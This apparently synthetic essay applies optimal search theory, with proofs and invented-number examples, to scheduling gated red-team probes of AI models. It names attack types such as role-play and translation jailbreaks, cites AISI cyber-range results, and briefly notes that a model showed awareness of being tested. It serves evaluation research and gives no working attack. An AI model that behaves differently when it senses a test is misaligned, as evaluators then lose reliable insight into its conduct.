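# Scheduling Staged Red-Team Tests with Optimal Search Theory

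## Search theory, red-teaming and tests that open in stages

Optimal search theory is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how to look for something when there is not enough time to look everywhere. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces it to the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group, which needed an efficient way to find enemy submarines during the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman laid the foundations there, and the US Coast Guard still uses them in its planning software for search and rescue. Koopman's central advice is to put each additional bit of effort where it is most likely to find the target.

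Red-teaming an AI model, which means attacking it on purpose to find out how it can do harm, is also a search. The testers don't know where the model's weaknesses are, any single test may miss one, and time is limited. Koopman's advice therefore seems useful to them, but they often can't run their tests in any order they like. An aircraft hunting a submarine can search almost any patch of sea first, whereas some red-team tests make sense only after another test, or become possible only if an earlier attack worked.

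### What red-teaming is

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. American planners kept the colours through the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using "red teams" to play the attacker when assessing classified computer systems.

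For AI, the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, describes red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, often by way of inputs that make a model behave badly. Two words help in treating this as a search. A *hazard* is a harmful behaviour or weakness of the model that the testers are trying to find, such as a customer-service bot's readiness to show one customer's orders to another. A *probe* is one test of the model, with a cost in time or money and some chance of revealing a hazard. (The same glossary uses "hazard" more widely, for any event or activity that could cause harm. The narrower sense suits a search, which needs a thing to find.)

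Practitioners do not agree on much beyond this. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six industry exercises and a large research literature, and found no consensus on the scope, structure or success criteria of a red-team exercise. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), acknowledged that the field had no best practices. CSET also points out that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The same is true of searches at sea, where a sighting proves that a submarine is there but a search that finds nothing leaves some chance that the lookout missed one.

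### What a test costs

Red teams use expert hours, model queries and computing time in very different proportions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests), in addition to testing by human experts and outside testers.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a much smaller exercise in which staff spent two weeks using AI models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud platform. The target was a computer system, not a model, but the spending figures are still useful. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, and one model found a serious and non-obvious attack for under £150. Staff time was the larger expense.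 Pointing a coding agent at the source code took the least effort to set up but used more human time than any other method, because experienced engineers had to separate the real problems from the noise. Estimates of what a probe requires therefore have to include the time needed to read its results.

Evaluators with bigger budgets still have to choose how to use them. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while quick release cycles leave less time to run them. In response, the institute built optstop, which ends a series of repeated trials once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials. Optstop tells an evaluator when to stop measuring, but a red team needs to know where to look next, which is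 the question Koopman addressed. Benchmarks are also meant to give an accurate average, whereas a single rare success can be all that a search for hazards is meant to find. For this reason, AISI made the tool demand more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

Testers who choose without a plan tend to choose what is easy. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, some people working against the clock kept returning to the same risk area because it readily produced harmful outputs, and areas that are harder to attack may have gone completely untested. These testers were doing something close to what Koopman advised, since they went where they found the most per minute. Their mistake was to count every harmful output as a discovery, even the tenth of the same sort. Any rule that maximises discoveries needs a definition of discovery that excludes what the team already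 knows.

### The search problem, and how far it fits

In the basic problem, a single target is in one of several places, called cells. The searcher starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability that the target is in each cell, and has a limited amount of effort to divide among the cells. The searcher also knows a *detection function*, which gives the probability that a given amount of effort in a cell will find the target if it is there. More effort in the right cell raises this probability, but it may never reach certainty. A plan specifies how much effort has gone into each cell by each moment, and a good plan makes the overall probability of detection as high as possible.

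Both inputs are open to some doubt. Hong assumes, as is usual in the field, that the detection function follows from physical laws or from reliable estimates based on repeated testing. The prior is the searcher's own opinion, and "optimal" in search theory means optimal given what the searcher believes. Hong proves that a plan that is optimal under the searcher's prior can have a lower true chance of success, at every moment of the search, than some other plan. For example, if the wreck lies to the west, a searcher with good reasons for starting in the east will do worse than one who happens to start in the west.

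With that understood, most of the elements have a counterpart in red-teaming.

| Search theory | Red-teaming | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Hazard | Doubtful: a model may have several hazards or none, and nobody knows the number |
| Place | A region of the model's possible inputs, such as one type of attack aimed at one type of harm | Doubtful: regions overlap, and somebody has to draw them |
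| Prior | Probability, before testing, that a hazard is in a given region | Good in form, though the numbers rest largely on judgement |
| Effort | Expert hours, queries and computing | Fair: several currencies instead of one |
| Detection function | Chance that a given effort in a region finds a hazard that is there | Good in form, but testers must estimate it for each kind of probe |
| Search plan | Schedule of probes | Good, as long as testers can run the probes in any order |

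A model's hazard doesn't have a single "place" the way a submarine does. A role-playing trick and a translation trick may both draw the same forbidden instructions out of a model. When a searcher fails to find a submarine in one patch of sea, the probability for every other patch goes up, because the submarine has to be somewhere. But when a model resists the role-playing trick, the translation trick may well become less likely to work, since the same safety training could have blocked both.

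People who build automated searches have already run into this problem. *Chai* (2026) presents a system that looks for misuse of cryptography in software. Its designers had a list of attack families, but these overlapped too heavily to divide up the search space, so the designers merged them into separate clusters, one for each trust boundary (a border at which a program should stop taking data on trust). The clusters were too coarse for allocating effort, so the designers paired each cluster with a type of operation and used the pairs as their units. The same approach could probably work for language models, but people would have to choose the units, and a schedule that is optimal for one choice need not be optimal for another.

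The other weak point is the assumption of a single target. A red team keeps searching after it finds one hazard, and it also wants to know how many remain. Hazards also don't always stay the same. OpenAI fixes and retests jailbreaks as people report them, and outside evaluators of GPT-5.6 saw that it occasionally showed awareness of being tested.

### Two kinds of gate

In Koopman's setting, every place can be searched from the start. A gate is a condition that makes a probe unavailable until something else has happened.

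An *examination gate* opens once the testers have run certain other probes, whatever those probes found. Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that can act through software) a tool for handling office files. The testers must first survey the tool's permissions, such as permission to delete files or share them with outsiders. Once they have finished the survey, they can test how the agent uses each permission, even if the survey found nothing alarming.

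Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a working arrangement of this sort from the Chinese company Tencent. Their system tests agents purely by talking to them, and because each exchange costs money, they write that "coverage must be purchased". A reconnaissance stage first profiles what the agent can do. Four automated workers, each responsible for one family of attacks, then start from that profile, and a worker whose attacks need a capability the agent lacks sends at most one light probe before it stops. So the content of the survey does matter, but it matters by changing the odds. Testing the document retrieval of an agent that cannot retrieve documents is pointless, which is different from being locked out. (The workers also hold back their heavier attacks until lighter ones have failed. That is thrift and not a gate, since the testers could have started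 with the heavy ones.)

A *success gate* opens only if an earlier probe achieved its aim. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a company's network. The hazard is the model's ability to carry out an attack. They test it on a simulated network in which the second machine can be reached only from the first. If the model never gets into the first machine, the testers learn nothing about what it would have done on the second.

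AISI builds simulated networks of this kind, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. When AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, the average number of steps completed on a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best run overall completed 22. Every run therefore left at least ten steps undone, and the experiment gave little evidence of how the models would have handled them. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the whole range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Even with the better model, a tester who had planned work for the final stage would have lost the chance to do it in four of ten attempts.

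Such chains come from the attacks and the safeguards, not from how people happen to build tests. The attack found in AISI's cloud exercise needed five steps. OpenAI argues that severe harm in general requires a chain of successful steps, and it deliberately places safeguards all along that chain. A developer who follows this strategy is building success gates, which a red team has to get through or find a way to test behind.

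The two gates affect a schedule quite differently. In an example with invented numbers, a one-hour test has a 30% chance of exposing a hazard. A two-hour probe, which cannot expose anything by itself, comes before the test.

- If the two-hour probe is a survey and the gate is an examination gate, three hours of work buy a 30% chance of discovery, or 10 percentage points per hour.
- If the two-hour probe is an attack that works one time in five and the gate is a success gate, the testers always spend the two hours but reach the third only one time in five. On average, 2.2 hours buy a 6% chance, or about 2.7 points per hour.

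An unrelated test that offers 5 points per hour looks worse than the first package and better than the second. The testers know how long an examination gate will take to open, but a success gate may never open, however long they work on it. A schedule with only examination gates can be a single list that the testers work through until they find something, but one with a success gate needs instructions for both outcomes, including how to use the hours set aside for tests that they can no longer run.

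### The question

The most direct way to apply Koopman's advice to red-teaming is the *myopic rule*, which is to run the available probe with the highest chance of discovery per unit of effort. The rule is myopic because it ignores what a probe makes possible afterwards, which is a clear concern when tests are gated. The two-hour survey in the example has no chance of exposing a hazard, so a tester who followed the rule strictly would put it off until every available test with any chance had been run, however promising the tests it opens.

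A team has a list of probes, each with a cost and an estimated chance of revealing a hazard, and gates of one or both kinds restrict the order in which the probes can be run. Is the myopic rule still optimal under some arrangements of gates? Where it is not, can a corrected rule that credits a probe for what it opens produce an optimal schedule with a feasible amount of computation? Or does the whole approach fail? "Optimal" also needs a precise definition, because finding a hazard as early as possible and having the best chance of finding one by a fixed deadline can require different schedules.

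Operations researchers have worked on parts of this problem under other names. In "expanding search", a searcher can reach a new area only from one already searched. *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) covers both this problem and the scheduling of jobs that have prerequisites. *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* (2016) explains how a standard version of the scheduling problem is equivalent to a search problem. Both papers are directly relevant to examination gates.

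The nearest published work in AI is *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies how to choose the next attack from a fixed library of jailbreaks when the number of attempts is limited. It counts the resources used to choose an attack as well as those used to run it. *VCAO* (2026) has something closer to gates. It models the search for flaws in operating-system kernels as a game in which an attacker moves along a graph of possible attack paths and a defender divides a budget among the points on it. Neither paper applies Koopman's theory to staged tests of a model, and literature searches in early December 2026 found no published work that does. Scheduling such tests for AI models therefore means borrowing theorems about lost objects and factory jobs, then checking whether their assumptions still hold.

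## Koopman's rule for dividing search effort

The myopic rule needs no correction in the setting Koopman studied, where the searcher may look anywhere from the start. The proofs are short enough to give in full, and each step matters because it uses a premise that a gate or a language model may violate.

### From submarines to a general theory

*Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), a report for the US Coast Guard, dates the Navy group's first work on search to 1942. Koopman joined in 1943, and he and a few colleagues had the job of combining the group's results into one coherent theory. Their 1946 report was secret at first, but Koopman published its theory in three papers in 1956 and 1957. The last, Koopman (1957), covers much the same content as one chapter of the report but uses a considerably different method.

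Koopman had solved the problem for one detection function. In *The Theory of Search*, Charnes and Cooper (1958) treated the case of separate cells as a convex programming problem, which a computer could solve with dependable algorithms. De Guenin, who worked for the oil company Esso Standard, extended the theory to other detection functions in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961). *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) mentions oil exploration and mine prospecting as searches that Koopman's function doesn't describe well.

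Lawrence Stone, the co-author of the Coast Guard report, then developed the mathematics more fully in a 1975 book that won the Lanchester Prize in operations research. In *Search Theory* (2017), a magazine profile published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations researchers, Stone recalls that Koopman thought the book had too much measure theory and too little physics, and that he objected to subjective probabilities. Stone responds that the results are hard to apply without subjective probabilities.

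The theory has been used in real searches, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. In 1968 searchers found the wreck of the submarine *Scorpion* within 260 yards of the cell to which analysts had given the highest probability. The submarine had been lost in May, but poor sensors prolonged the search until October. In the 1970s, Navy planners planned some hunts for Soviet submarines by hand and others with a computer system built on the theory. Frost and Stone report that, by one definition of success, 73% of the 48 computer-planned searches succeeded, compared with 32% of the 157 planned by hand. But the system also had better models of how submarines move and how well sonar buoys detect them, so the rule for dividing effort explains at most part of the gain.

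### The equal-rate condition

Suppose that a target is in one of n places, and that the searcher's prior gives place i the probability pᵢ. If the searcher spends zᵢ hours in place i and the target is there, the chance of finding it is dᵢ(zᵢ), where dᵢ is the detection function for that place. The overall chance of success adds up, over all the places, the chance that the target is there and the searcher finds it. With a budget of T hours, the problem is therefore to maximise

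p₁d₁(z₁) + p₂d₂(z₂) + … + pₙdₙ(zₙ)

subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ = T, with no zᵢ below zero.

The slope of the detection function after zᵢ hours is dᵢ′(zᵢ). The product pᵢdᵢ′(zᵢ) is the *marginal detection rate* of place i, the extra probability of success per extra hour spent there. Koopman's theory assumes falling returns, so each extra hour spent in a place adds less than the one before.

Now take any division of the hours and move one minute from place j to place i. The searcher gains a minute at place i's rate and loses a minute at place j's rate. If place i has the higher rate, the move is an improvement, so the original division wasn't the best one. In the best division no such move can help, which means that there must be some number λ such that

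- pᵢdᵢ′(zᵢ) = λ in every place that receives any effort, and
- pᵢdᵢ′(0) ≤ λ in every place that receives none.

The second line is an inequality because a place that gets no search time may have a rate well below λ. The searcher can't improve the plan by moving time from there to another place, because there is no time to move.

So far this shows only that the best division must meet the condition. With falling returns the converse holds too. Let z be a division that meets the condition and y any other division of the same T hours. A curve with a falling slope never rises above its tangent line, so

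dᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ dᵢ(zᵢ) + dᵢ′(zᵢ)(yᵢ − zᵢ).

Multiplying by pᵢ and adding over the places shows that the chance of success under y is at most the chance under z plus the sum of pᵢdᵢ′(zᵢ)(yᵢ − zᵢ). The rate pᵢdᵢ′(zᵢ) equals λ where zᵢ is positive. Where zᵢ is zero, the rate is at most λ and yᵢ − zᵢ can't be negative. The sum is therefore at most λ times the total of the differences yᵢ − zᵢ. That total is zero because both divisions use T hours, so no other division has a higher chance of success than z.

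To find λ, the searcher can start with a value so high that no place gets any effort, then lower it. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, describes λ as the minimum attractiveness a place needs to enter the allocation. As λ falls, places enter and the required hours grow, and the searcher stops when the hours add up to the budget. If an hour costs more in some places than in others, the same argument works with rates per pound instead of per hour.

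### Two hours and three places

A worked example needs a definite detection function. Koopman's is the exponential one, and Braga (1974), in *An Introduction to Search Theory*, derives it from a searcher who wanders through an area at random. In each short stretch of time h, the searcher has a chance h of finding a target that is there and not yet found, whatever has happened before. The probability of detection then grows according to

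d(z + h) = d(z) + (1 − d(z))·h,

which says that success by the later moment means success already, or failure so far followed by success in the last stretch. As h shrinks this becomes d′(z) = 1 − d(z), and the solution that starts from zero is d(z) = 1 − e^(−z). With these units, one hour in the right place finds the target 63% of the time.

The exponential function is a cautious choice for searches at sea. An aircraft that flew perfectly parallel tracks would do better than the function predicts because it would never cover the same water twice, but navigation errors cause overlaps and gaps. In red-teaming, the function would fit a tester whose attempts each have the same small chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts.

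Suppose that the priors for three places A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the searcher has two hours. The slope of the detection function is e^(−z), so the condition for a place that receives effort is pᵢe^(−zᵢ) = λ, or zᵢ = ln(pᵢ/λ). If all three places receive effort, adding up the hours gives

ln(0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 / λ³) = 2,

and λ is about 0.16. That puts 1.14 hours in A, 0.63 in B and 0.23 in C. All three are positive, so the assumption that every place receives some effort was right.

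| Division of two hours | A | B | C | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the likeliest place | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 43.2% |
| Equal split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 48.7% |
| In proportion to the prior | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 51.7% |
| Equal marginal rates | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 52.1% |

The worst plan in the table follows from a hasty reading of "look where the target most likely is". After two hours in A, another hour there adds very little, while B and C are still unsearched. The best plan beats the equal split by about three and a half percentage points. It beats dividing the time in proportion to the prior by less than half a point, so a team that uses the proportional split to avoid calculating logarithms loses almost nothing here.

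Much of the benefit of Koopman's rule can come from not searching the least likely places. Braga tries six ways of dividing a two-hour search among four equal cells with priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An even split finds the target 39.4% of the time. The best of the six, at about 45%, ignores the least likely cell and divides the time among the others in proportion to their priors. Solving for equal rates gives 45.6%, again with no time spent on the fourth cell. Engler shows that Koopman's original two-region model can also leave a region out. If one region is sufficiently more likely than the other, given the effort available, the searcher should ignore the less likely one.

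In the three-place example, the rates start at 50, 30 and 20 percentage points per hour, so the searcher works only in A. After about 31 minutes A's rate has fallen to 30, level with B's, and the searcher begins to split the time equally between A and B. At 79 minutes both rates have fallen to 20, level with C's, and the searcher splits the last 41 minutes equally among all three. Following the myopic rule in this way produces the best two-hour plan, and the searcher never needs to know how long the whole search will be.

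### What failure does to the odds

A search that finds nothing is still informative. The probability that the target is in place i and the searcher has missed it is pᵢ(1 − dᵢ(zᵢ)). By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the target is in place i after a failed search is this number divided by its sum over all places.

In the example, the best plan leaves a probability of 0.16 in each of A, B and C. After two hours without a find, each place therefore has a probability of one third. C has risen from 20% to 33% even though the searcher spent nearly 14 minutes there. An equal split shrinks all three probabilities by the same factor, so the odds are still 50 to 30 to 20 and A is still the most promising place for the next minute. That is a sign that A should have had more time.

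The missed probabilities level out because the detection function is exponential. For this function, d′(z) equals 1 − d(z), so the marginal rate pᵢdᵢ′(zᵢ) equals the missed probability pᵢ(1 − dᵢ(zᵢ)), and making the rates equal also makes the missed probabilities equal. Hong (2022) proves the corresponding result for a target anywhere on a continuous map: the updated probability is the same everywhere the searcher has been. On a graph it looks like a hill with its top cut off, and the flat top widens as the search goes on.

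Flatness depends on every place being equally easy to search. If an hour in one place is only half as effective, so that its detection function is 1 − e^(−z/2), equal rates leave that place twice as likely as each of the others to hold the target after a failed search. The searcher should accept this imbalance because another hour there would be no more productive than an hour elsewhere.

Koopman found that a searcher who recalculates after every failure does no better than one who writes the whole plan in advance. Engler goes through his argument for two regions. If the searcher divides one amount of effort optimally, then divides a second amount optimally using the updated odds, each region gets the same total as if both amounts had been divided at once. This is because the searcher can learn only one thing before the search ends, that the target hasn't turned up yet, and the original plan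 already allowed for that. A success gate is different because the result of a probe there can change the plan without ending the search.

### When effort comes in separate looks

Red-teamers run whole probes, not arbitrarily thin slices of effort, so they need the discrete version of the theory. In this version each look in place i costs cᵢ and has an *overlook probability* αᵢ, which is the chance of missing a target that is there. Looks miss independently of one another. For the k-th look in place i to make the discovery, the target has to be there, the first k − 1 looks must have missed it, and this one must not. The value of that look, in probability of discovery per unit of cost, is

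pᵢ(1 − αᵢ)αᵢ^(k−1) / cᵢ.

Making the looks in descending order of this value gives the lowest possible expected cost of finding the target. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits this rule to David Blackwell, whose solution Matula reported in 1964, and independently to Black, who published in 1965. If looks never miss, each place needs only one, and the rule reduces to ordering the places by pᵢ/cᵢ. Bellman had that result in 1957, and it is equivalent to a rule for scheduling factory jobs that Smith published in 1956.

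In this example with invented numbers, a model has one hazard, which a role-playing attack, a translation attack or an attack hidden in a long document would expose.

| Type of attack | Prior | Overlook probability | Hours per probe | Value of first probe (points per hour) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Translation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
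| Long document | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The descending order is translation, role-playing, long document, role-playing again, long document again, and then translation again. The most likely type of attack doesn't come first, because its probes are slow and miss half the time. Translation drops from first place to nearly last after a single failure because its probes rarely miss, so a second one is unlikely to find anything the first did not.

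The proof takes any schedule and compares two consecutive looks, X and Y, made in different places. Let x and y be their chances of finding the target, as judged before the search begins, and let a and b be their costs. Let S be the probability that the search is still going when it reaches the pair. The searcher makes the first look with probability S, and makes the second only if the first hasn't found the target.

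- With X first, the pair has an expected cost of aS + b(S − x).
- With Y first, the pair has an expected cost of bS + a(S − y).

The first minus the second is ay − bx, so putting X first takes less effort exactly when x/a is greater than y/b, that is, when X has the higher value. The rest of the schedule doesn't change, because the earlier looks come before the pair in both cases and the later looks begin after the same two failures.

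In the example, trying role-playing before translation takes an expected 2 + 1 × 0.75 = 2.75 hours for the pair. The reverse order takes 1 + 2 × 0.76 = 2.52 hours. The difference of 0.23 hours matches the formula.

The result for pairs extends to whole schedules. If every look can miss, any schedule with a finite expected cost must return to every place without limit, so it contains the same looks as the descending order, in some arrangement. The most valuable look can be moved to the front one swap at a time, and the expected cost never rises because each swap carries it past a look of equal or lower value. The second most valuable look can then be moved into second position in the same way, and so on. After n rounds, the first n looks are those of the descending order, and their expected cost is no more than that of the original schedule. Since this holds for every n, the expected cost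 of the whole descending order is also no more than that of the original schedule.

A list of looks sorted by value can be followed only if each place's first look comes before its second. Lidbetter notes that this is guaranteed here, because the values within a place fall at each look by the factor αᵢ. If the first look in a place included an expensive set-up and the second did not, the second could be more valuable, and the sorted list would be impossible to follow. Even ungated searches therefore have a small precedence problem, which doesn't affect the schedule as long as values fall with each look. *The Discrete Sequential Search Problem with Nonrandom Cost and Overlook Probabilities* covers searches in which costs and overlook probabilities vary from look to look, and gives a procedure for computing an optimal schedule when one exists.

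After k − 1 failures in place i, and any number elsewhere, the updated probability of place i is pᵢαᵢ^(k−1) divided by a total that is the same for every place. The look with the highest value on the original list therefore also has the highest current chance of discovery per unit of cost, so Blackwell and Black's rule is the myopic rule applied with updated probabilities. Lidbetter gives the simplest case, with two boxes, equal costs, equal priors and an overlook probability of one half. A failed look in the first box changes the probabilities to one third and two thirds, so the searcher goes to the second box, and a failure there makes them equal again.

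A tester doesn't need to update every probability after a failed look. The shared total cancels out of every comparison, so the value of a look depends only on that place's prior, overlook probability and cost, and on how many times the tester has looked there. This value is an *index*, a number calculated for each option from that option's data alone, and always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. A team with 200 types of attack needs 200 indices and a count of past probes for each type, and it recalculates only one index after each failure.

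The index can also be used when the searcher is allowed to give up. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, the searcher earns a reward for finding the object and may quit at any time. The paper proves that, if the reward is the same in every box, the best next move is either to search a box with the highest index value or to stop. If the rewards differ, this can fail, and an optimal searcher may never search the boxes with the highest index values. A red team that cares more about some hazards than others would have to account for this.

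### One schedule for every budget

The first half hour of the two-hour plan above was also the best half-hour plan. A plan like this is *uniformly optimal*, which means that at every moment it has the highest detection probability any plan could have reached with the effort spent so far.

Hong (2022) gives two reasons for wanting a uniformly optimal plan. It makes an early finish more likely, which saves money, and it remains the best plan if somebody cuts the budget halfway through. The second reason applies to a red team whose release date moves up by a week. A uniformly optimal plan also has the shortest expected time to detection. This expected time is the area under the curve 1 − P(t), where P(t) is the probability of having found the target by time t, and a plan that keeps P(t) as high as possible at every t minimizes that area.

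Such plans do not always exist. Suppose place A has a prior of 0.6 and needs two uninterrupted hours of searching, which give no result until the end, when detection is certain. Place B has a prior of 0.4 and needs one hour. Searching B is best if only one hour is available, with a 40% chance of success, and searching A is best if two are available, with a 60% chance. No single schedule achieves both, because a searcher who spends the first hour in B can't finish A by the end of the second.

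However, returns in A don't fall. Searching there yields nothing for two hours and then everything at once. For separate cells, Hong gives the standard sufficient condition that the detection function starts at zero and is continuous, increasing and concave. Concavity is the precise form of falling returns. On a continuous map, the requirement is much weaker and doesn't include concavity. The searcher can finish one part of a region before starting the rest, so even an all-or-nothing method makes steady progress across the whole region.

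Separate looks fall between these cases. When they all take the same effort, the descending order is uniformly optimal over whole numbers of looks, because no other n looks can have a higher total chance of discovery than its first n. When they take different amounts of effort, a budget can run out partway through a long look, and the order with the lowest expected effort may not be the best one for a given deadline.

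### The premises

These results rest on six premises.

1. There is one target, and it stays where it is. The updating after a failed search depends on this.
2. The searcher has a prior, and the plan is optimal only by that prior.
3. The searcher knows the detection function of every place, and returns fall as effort grows. In the discrete version this means a known overlook probability that stays the same from look to look, with independent misses.
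4. The searcher can choose any place at any time. The equal-rate condition depends on being free to move a minute from one place to another, and the exchange argument on being free to swap two neighbouring looks. A gate can forbid the swap.
5. Switching between places costs nothing. A boat or a person on foot breaks this premise, because each has to travel before searching somewhere new. Frost and Stone describe the resulting problem of finding the best path as basically equivalent to that of the travelling salesman, for which nobody has a fast general method.
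6. One searcher works, and makes one look at a time. The exchange argument assumes that the searcher knows the result of each look before paying for the next, which isn't so when several testers run probes side by side.

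## Ordering tests when some must be run before others

In the 1970s, operations researchers corrected the myopic rule for examination gates. The corrected rule still ranks by chance of discovery per hour, but it ranks groups of probes instead of single probes, so that a probe's ranking also reflects the later probes it makes possible.

### Six probes

Suppose a team has six probes with the invented numbers below. The model has at most one hazard. Each probe checks a different place and always finds the hazard if it is there.

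| Probe | Hours | Chance of finding the hazard | Points per hour | Must come after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2% | 1 | – |
| A2 | 1 | 10% | 10 | A1 |
| A3 | 1 | 30% | 30 | A2 |
| B1 | 1 | 8% | 8 | – |
| B2 | 4 | 8% | 2 | B1 |
| C | 2 | 12% | 6 | – |

The chances add up to 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that there is no hazard. In that case the team works through the whole list and stops after 11 hours.

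Under the myopic rule, the team can start with A1, B1 or C, and it picks B1 at 8 points per hour. That opens B2, but C is worth more, so C comes next, then B2, and only then the three A probes. A3, by far the best probe on the list, comes last. To get the average time until the team finds the hazard or runs out of probes, multiply each probe's chance by the hour at which it ends, and add 11 hours for the 30% of cases without a hazard:

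0.08×1 + 0.12×3 + 0.08×7 + 0.02×9 + 0.10×10 + 0.30×11 + 0.30×11 = 8.78 hours.

Looking one probe further ahead only partly fixes the problem. A1 and A2 together yield 12 points in three hours, or 4 per hour. This moves them ahead of B2 but not B1 or C, and the average falls to 7.42 hours.

To judge the value of running A1, the team has to consider the probes through A3. An *initial set* is a set of probes that contains every prerequisite of its members, so the team could run it before any other probes. Its *search density* is its total chance of discovery divided by its total cost.

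| Initial set | Hours | Chance | Density (points per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2% | 1.0 |
| A1, A2 | 3 | 12% | 4.0 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 4 | 42% | 10.5 |
| B1 | 1 | 8% | 8.0 |
| B1, B2 | 5 | 16% | 3.2 |
| C | 2 | 12% | 6.0 |

There are 17 other initial sets, but all of them combine sets from this table, such as A1 with C, and a combination is never denser than its densest part. The team therefore starts with A1, A2 and A3. If all three find nothing, the original numbers still give the right ranking of the rest: B1 at 8, then C at 6, then B2 at 2. The average is now

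0.02×2 + 0.10×3 + 0.30×4 + 0.08×5 + 0.12×7 + 0.08×11 + 0.30×11 = 6.96 hours.

The other 59 permitted orders all have higher averages, though a team that had to stop after three hours might prefer one of them. All of the saving comes from cases with a hazard, where the team now finds it after 5.2 hours on average instead of 7.8.

The case for starting with the A probes depends on the 30% chance assigned to A3. They belong first as long as that chance is above 20%, the point at which the package is only as dense as B1. With these numbers, overestimating A3's chance adds less time than ignoring A3. If the chance were really 5%, the schedule would take about 17 minutes longer on average than the best one for that case, while following the myopic rule in the original example adds nearly two hours.

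### The densest package goes first

*Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (Geiger and Barnett, 1991) retells the treasure hunt that Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane used in 1975 to pose the general problem. An unknown number of chests are buried at several sites. The diggers remove the earth in one-foot slices, and they know what each slice costs and how likely it is that a chest lies just below it. They want to find one chest as cheaply as possible. They can dig a slice only after removing everything above it, so an unpromising slice can be worth digging to reach the next one.

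Kadane and Simon (1977), in *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems*, extended the solution to a wider class of problems under any arrangement of examination gates. They showed that an optimal strategy starts with the initial set that has the highest ratio of success to cost, runs it in its own best order, and then applies the same rule to whatever is left. The proofs are in their 1975 report, *Optimal Detection Search*. The class includes two cases that matter for red-teaming.

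- There is one hazard in one place, as in the example. The chances of the probes in a set simply add up, and so do the hours, so the ratio is the search density.
- Each place may hold a hazard of its own, independently of the others, and the team stops at the first discovery. The treasure hunt is of this kind. The ratio is now the chance that at least one probe in the set succeeds, divided by the expected hours, which allow for the fact that a success ends the work.

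If the hazards in the six-probe example were independent, the package of A probes would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98×0.90×0.70, or 38.3%. It would take 2 + 0.98 + 0.98×0.90 = 3.86 hours on average, which gives 9.9 points per hour instead of 10.5. The best order would stay the same, with an average of 7.61 hours compared with 8.95 for the myopic rule. However, an extra one-hour probe with no prerequisites and a 10% chance of success would belong after the A probes if there is only one hazard, and before them if the hazards are independent.

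Kadane and Simon also let a successful probe cost a different amount from a failed one. With a single hazard, the cost of success doesn't affect the best order, because each probe has the same chance of being the successful one wherever it comes in the schedule. A team can therefore ignore the day it will spend writing up a discovery when it orders its probes. With independent hazards, the order affects which hazard the team finds first, so write-up time matters if it differs between discoveries.

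The proof for a single hazard is short. Let M be the initial set with the highest density, ρ, and take any permitted schedule. Other probes may come before the members of M or between them, so the schedule has the form

B₁, M₁, B₂, M₂, …, Bₖ, Mₖ, and then the rest,

where the groups M₁ to Mₖ make up M and the groups B₁ to Bₖ are intruders. Now move all of M to the front and leave the order otherwise unchanged. This violates no gate, because M contains its own prerequisites. Write p for the total chance of a group and c for its total cost. When a group Mⱼ moves ahead of a group Bᵢ, the discoveries in Mⱼ come c(Bᵢ) hours sooner and those in Bᵢ come c(Mⱼ) hours later. The total saving is therefore the sum of

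p(Mⱼ)c(Bᵢ) − p(Bᵢ)c(Mⱼ)

over all pairs in which Bᵢ used to come before Mⱼ. Two facts stop this sum from being negative.

- For any i, the groups of M from Mᵢ onwards have a combined density of at least ρ. The groups before them form an initial set, whose density can't exceed ρ. Since M as a whole has density ρ, the remainder can't fall below it.
- For any j, the intruders up to Bⱼ have a combined density of at most ρ. Together with M they form an initial set, and if they were denser than ρ, that set would be denser than M.

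The positive terms therefore add up to at least ρ times the sum of c(Mⱼ)c(Bᵢ), and the negative terms add up to at most the same amount, so moving M to the front never makes the schedule worse.

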